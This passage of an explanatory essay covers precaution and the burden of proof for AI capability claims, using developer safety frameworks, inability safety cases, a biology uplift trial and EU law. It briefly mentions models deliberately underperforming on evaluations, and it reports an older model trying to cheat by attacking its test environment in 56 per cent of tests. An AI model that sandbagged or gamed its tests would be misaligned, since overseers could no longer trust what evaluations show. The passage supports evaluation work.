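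The challenge is fair in that it applies equally to both sides. One could object that people are often justified in denying that something has a property without naming what it lacks. Hardly anyone can say exactly which feature a thermostat would need to be conscious, yet people are right to doubt that it is. This objection is weaker for a system that can discuss whether it is conscious, though how much weaker depends on whether conversation is evidence of consciousness.

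The table shows what each claim about a testable ability requires. X stands for a task with an agreed standard of success.

| Claim | What the person who makes it owes | What a critic owes in reply |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can't do X yet" | Failed tests of the best current systems, with serious elicitation and some estimate of how often the tests would detect the ability | A setup in which a current system does X, or a reason to think the tests would miss it |
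| "AI won't do X by this method" | A proof or well-tested regularity that covers larger networks built the same way, and any tools they may use | A system built that way that does X, or a gap between the proof and real networks |
| "No machine will ever do X" | A law or proof that also covers methods nobody has invented, and a reason why brains can do X but machines can't | A flaw in the argument; a working machine would also do, but isn't required |
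| "It is possible for AI to do X" | A system that does X, or a positive reason to think nothing prevents it; the lack of an impossibility proof is not enough | An obstacle that applies to every machine |
| "AI will probably do X" | Evidence for a probability above 50 per cent, such as measured trends or the record of similar tasks | Evidence for a lower probability |
| "AI will do X by 2035" | All of that, plus evidence about the rate of progress | Evidence that progress will be slower; after 2035, the result |

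## What changes when a mistake would be costly?

Ann can keep her 2 per cent estimate for years without acting on it, because little depends on whether a network ever wins a literary prize. A company with a new model must decide whether to release, restrict or withhold it, even if it isn't sure whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and each choice has drawbacks. People who agree about what a model can probably do may therefore still disagree about what its developer should do.

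### When a 2 per cent chance is enough

Suppose a precaution costs c and would completely prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen if the model has some dangerous ability. Let p be the probability that it does. Without the precaution, the average loss is p × L, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > c/L

If c is 1 and L is 100, the threshold is 1 per cent. Suppose Ann has to decide about 100 new models and gives each a 2 per cent chance of having the ability. Precautions for all of them would cost 100. Without precautions, she should expect about two losses, which would cost 200. So she should take the precaution every time, although she expects it to be unnecessary for about 98 of the models.

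Someone who puts the chance at half a per cent should not take the precaution, even though he, like Ann, can't rule out the ability.

A real precaution may prevent only part of the loss. If Ann's filter prevented only half of it, the threshold would double to 2 per cent, and she would have no reason to prefer either choice. A filter that stops attackers from using a model may also stop people defending their computers. If that raised the total cost from 1 to 3, Ann should do without the filter. The rule also counts only average losses, and people may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster from which nobody could recover.

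### Black holes at CERN

The Facebook discussion that prompted Häggström's post about vulgopopperians was partly about this rule. Someone asked Dubhashi whether superintelligence by 2100 might be improbable and still deserve attention, given what was at stake. Dubhashi replied sarcastically that he and Lappin also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, and destroying the world. Häggström answered that the crucial difference was that physicists had published strong arguments that a catastrophe at CERN's collider was improbable, whereas people who dismissed the danger from AI had only a hunch.

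The argument he cited is a good example of how to rule something out. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, the collider could produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, but in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that they would not evaporate.

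Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already cause collisions on Earth several times more energetic than the collider's. The Earth's survival is reassuring but not conclusive, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might fly straight through the planet. One made in the collider might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones.

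How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions alter gravity. If this distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), the solar system won't last long enough for the black hole to grow significantly. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

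Some doubt remains, as with any proof. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but it argues that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety assessment is wrong, which it puts at something like one in 10 or one in 100. The chance of disaster would be that high only if any mistake in the assessment meant that the Earth was doomed. If the argument about stars failed, the black holes would still almost certainly evaporate, so the real risk is far smaller than this limit.

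Häggström was right to reject the comparison, because astronomers can check whether ancient stars have survived, but nobody has a billion-year record of superintelligent machines. Still, we can't infer how likely a catastrophe is from the lack of a safety argument. Someone in the same discussion asked whether people have to compute a probability for every crazy scenario before they may call other things more pressing. Nobody can do that, and Häggström's reply doesn't supply a probability for the threshold rule, but it does show that his critics weren't entitled to treat that probability as zero.

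### Which precautions would this justify?

If "we can't rule it out" were enough to justify a precaution, it would justify almost anything, including opposite policies. A government would have to ban the next model because it might help someone start a pandemic, and also hurry its release because it might help to stop one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which he thought would forbid every option, including doing nothing.

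The threshold rule is harder to apply when the possible loss is very large. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* says that most physicists considered a disaster at CERN extremely unlikely but didn't declare it impossible, and asks how probable the destruction of humanity has to be before it outweighs an activity's benefits. The rule sets the threshold at c/L, so if we count extinction as a trillion times worse than the precaution, any chance above one in a trillion would justify the precaution. Nobody can distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a billion or one in a trillion trillion.

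Philosophers have suggested tests that a precaution should pass. Stephen Gardiner would count only realistic threats, so showing that a threat is conceivable isn't enough. Daniel Steel requires consistency, so the standard of evidence that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers those that provide the same protection at a lower cost.

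A ban on all language models based only on possible disasters fails Steel's consistency test, because a ban could lead to disaster too. A narrow filter for dangerous questions about viruses does better, because there is evidence of a threat and the filter leaves most other uses alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping to develop virology protocols. People then have to discuss the evidence, though they can still disagree about how much of it makes a threat realistic.

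### How developers use "cannot rule out"

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a policy that required stronger protections for some models, including any that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the model did clearly better than its predecessor on related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. The company therefore couldn't rule out that the model needed the protections, and continued testing after the release.

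The precaution was narrow. Separate models monitored conversations and blocked certain information, at first only about biological weapons. This needed more computing power and would block some harmless requests, though organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions. The company also strengthened its defences against theft of the model's parameters. It said it might drop the stronger protections if they proved unnecessary, and it concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection. Anthropic was therefore responding to specific evidence about this model rather than to every conceivable danger.

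OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development as well. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

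On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had Critical ability. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

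Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own weaknesses. That lost work is part of c in the threshold rule, and it may be a large part if attackers can use other models.

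Within a month, OpenAI judged that its suspicion had been correct, but one case can't show how often such suspicions are right. The phrase "cannot rule out" is also vague. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", so the phrase, taken literally, would apply to every model. Developers evidently use it to mean that the results are uncomfortably close to a threshold. Neither company said in its announcement how probable the ability had to be, so outsiders can't tell whether either company would treat its next model the same way.

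### Showing that a model can't do something

Developers can also try to show that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. They may do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term "inability argument" for an argument that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

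Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work one out for cyberattacks. They start with the least demanding ways in which a model could cause serious harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. In their main example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in security uses the model to attack vital infrastructure. Somewhat simplified, the developer has to establish four claims:

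1. The scenarios include the easiest routes to serious harm.
2. Success in the tests, which are hacking exercises, is a good guide to success in a real attack.
3. With the model's help, the non-expert still does worse than an apprentice in cybersecurity.
4. The testers' elicitation was good enough, and the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge several ways this can fail. A developer with a product to sell has an incentive to choose exercises that the model does badly on. A government may have better data for further training than the testers do. Nobody can test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to watch for new ones and be ready to withdraw the model. Withdrawing it doesn't work once people have downloaded their own copies.

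Starting with the easiest scenarios has another weakness, because it assumes that what is easy for people is easy for models. Language models can write out Gödel's argument and still contradict themselves. Similarly, a model might fail at a beginner's attack but succeed at part of an expert's.

But an inability argument can be good enough without being certain. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims and that they are independent. The chance that all four are true is about 81 per cent, so the chance that at least one is false is about 19 per cent. If the model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous when at least one claim is false, and none when all are true, the overall chance that it is dangerous is about 0.9 per cent, just below the 1 per cent threshold from the earlier example. If the 5 per cent were 10 per cent, the overall chance would be about 1.9 per cent,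 and the argument would no longer be good enough.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to relying so heavily on tests at the time of release. They point out that engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to consider hazards from the start, for instance by changing the training to limit what a model learns about weapons. This is good advice, but aircraft engineers have a theory that connects their design decisions to what the aircraft will do. Developers of neural networks mostly lack such a theory, so they have to rely more on tests.

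Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked dangerous abilities, and had to rely on evidence about its safeguards and behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also gave both models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding system. The older model tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. These results are encouraging, but a model that has dangerous abilities may behave differently outside the tested conditions.

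### A trial that found no difference

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 experiment on whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

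Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This result doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices trying to make viruses.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had assumed that about 19 per cent of people would succeed without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Suppose you had thought AI was equally likely to double the odds or make no difference. Suppose also that a trial of something useless has a 5 per cent chance of showing a significant benefit. A finding of no significant benefit should then lower your estimate for doubling only from 50 per cent to about 40.

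Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might reduce a novice's chances by a quarter, or it might more than double them. The trial is strong evidence that these models do not make ordinary novices ten times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

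Other details suggest that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. People with more practice might have got more out of the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

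Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and the researchers used it without the filters that Anthropic had added to the public version. The results don't show that this precaution was necessary or that it was wasted. If the threshold is anywhere near 1 per cent, a 40 per cent chance that AI doubles a novice's odds would be far too high to ignore.

### A presumption in European law

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators don't have to wait for such evidence. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it is as capable as the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then has extra duties, including testing the model, protecting it against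 theft, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

A developer can try to rebut the presumption by submitting evidence with its notification that its model is an exception, because its specific characteristics keep it from posing the large-scale risks the law covers. It might show, for example, that the training was so inefficient that the model is far less capable than its rivals. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the extra duties apply, so the developer loses if the evidence is unclear.

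The amount of computation is easy to calculate, often before training has finished, but it is only a rough guide to ability because the quality of the training text also matters. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission apply the extra duties to models below the limit. The presumption makes sense as a precaution because the duties don't stop a developer from selling its model. The Commission only has to believe that large models are dangerous often enough to justify checking them, not that a particular model is dangerous.

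### If a machine might suffer

The philosopher Jonathan Birch applies similar reasoning to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he argues that we shouldn't wait for certainty before protecting a being that may be sentient. If the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, he thinks we should look for precautions in proportion to the risk. Panels of ordinary citizens would help judge what is proportionate. A bare possibility of sentience, as with a thermostat, isn't enough. Birch also warns that a language model's talk about its feelings is poor evidence of sentience.

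In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called work on the welfare of AI models premature and dangerous. He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, and he feared that people would become attached to machines that only seem conscious and campaign for the machines' rights at the expense of people and animals. This is a strong objection to giving chatbots legal rights, which could do great harm, but a weaker one to a small measure like Anthropic's 2025 decision to let some Claude models end abusive conversations.

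Precautions about sentience may also be harder to withdraw. Anthropic could drop its filters if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 couldn't help anyone make a weapon. But if no agreed test can show that a model feels nothing, a precaution on its behalf might have to stay in place indefinitely, and even a small yearly burden could add up over time.
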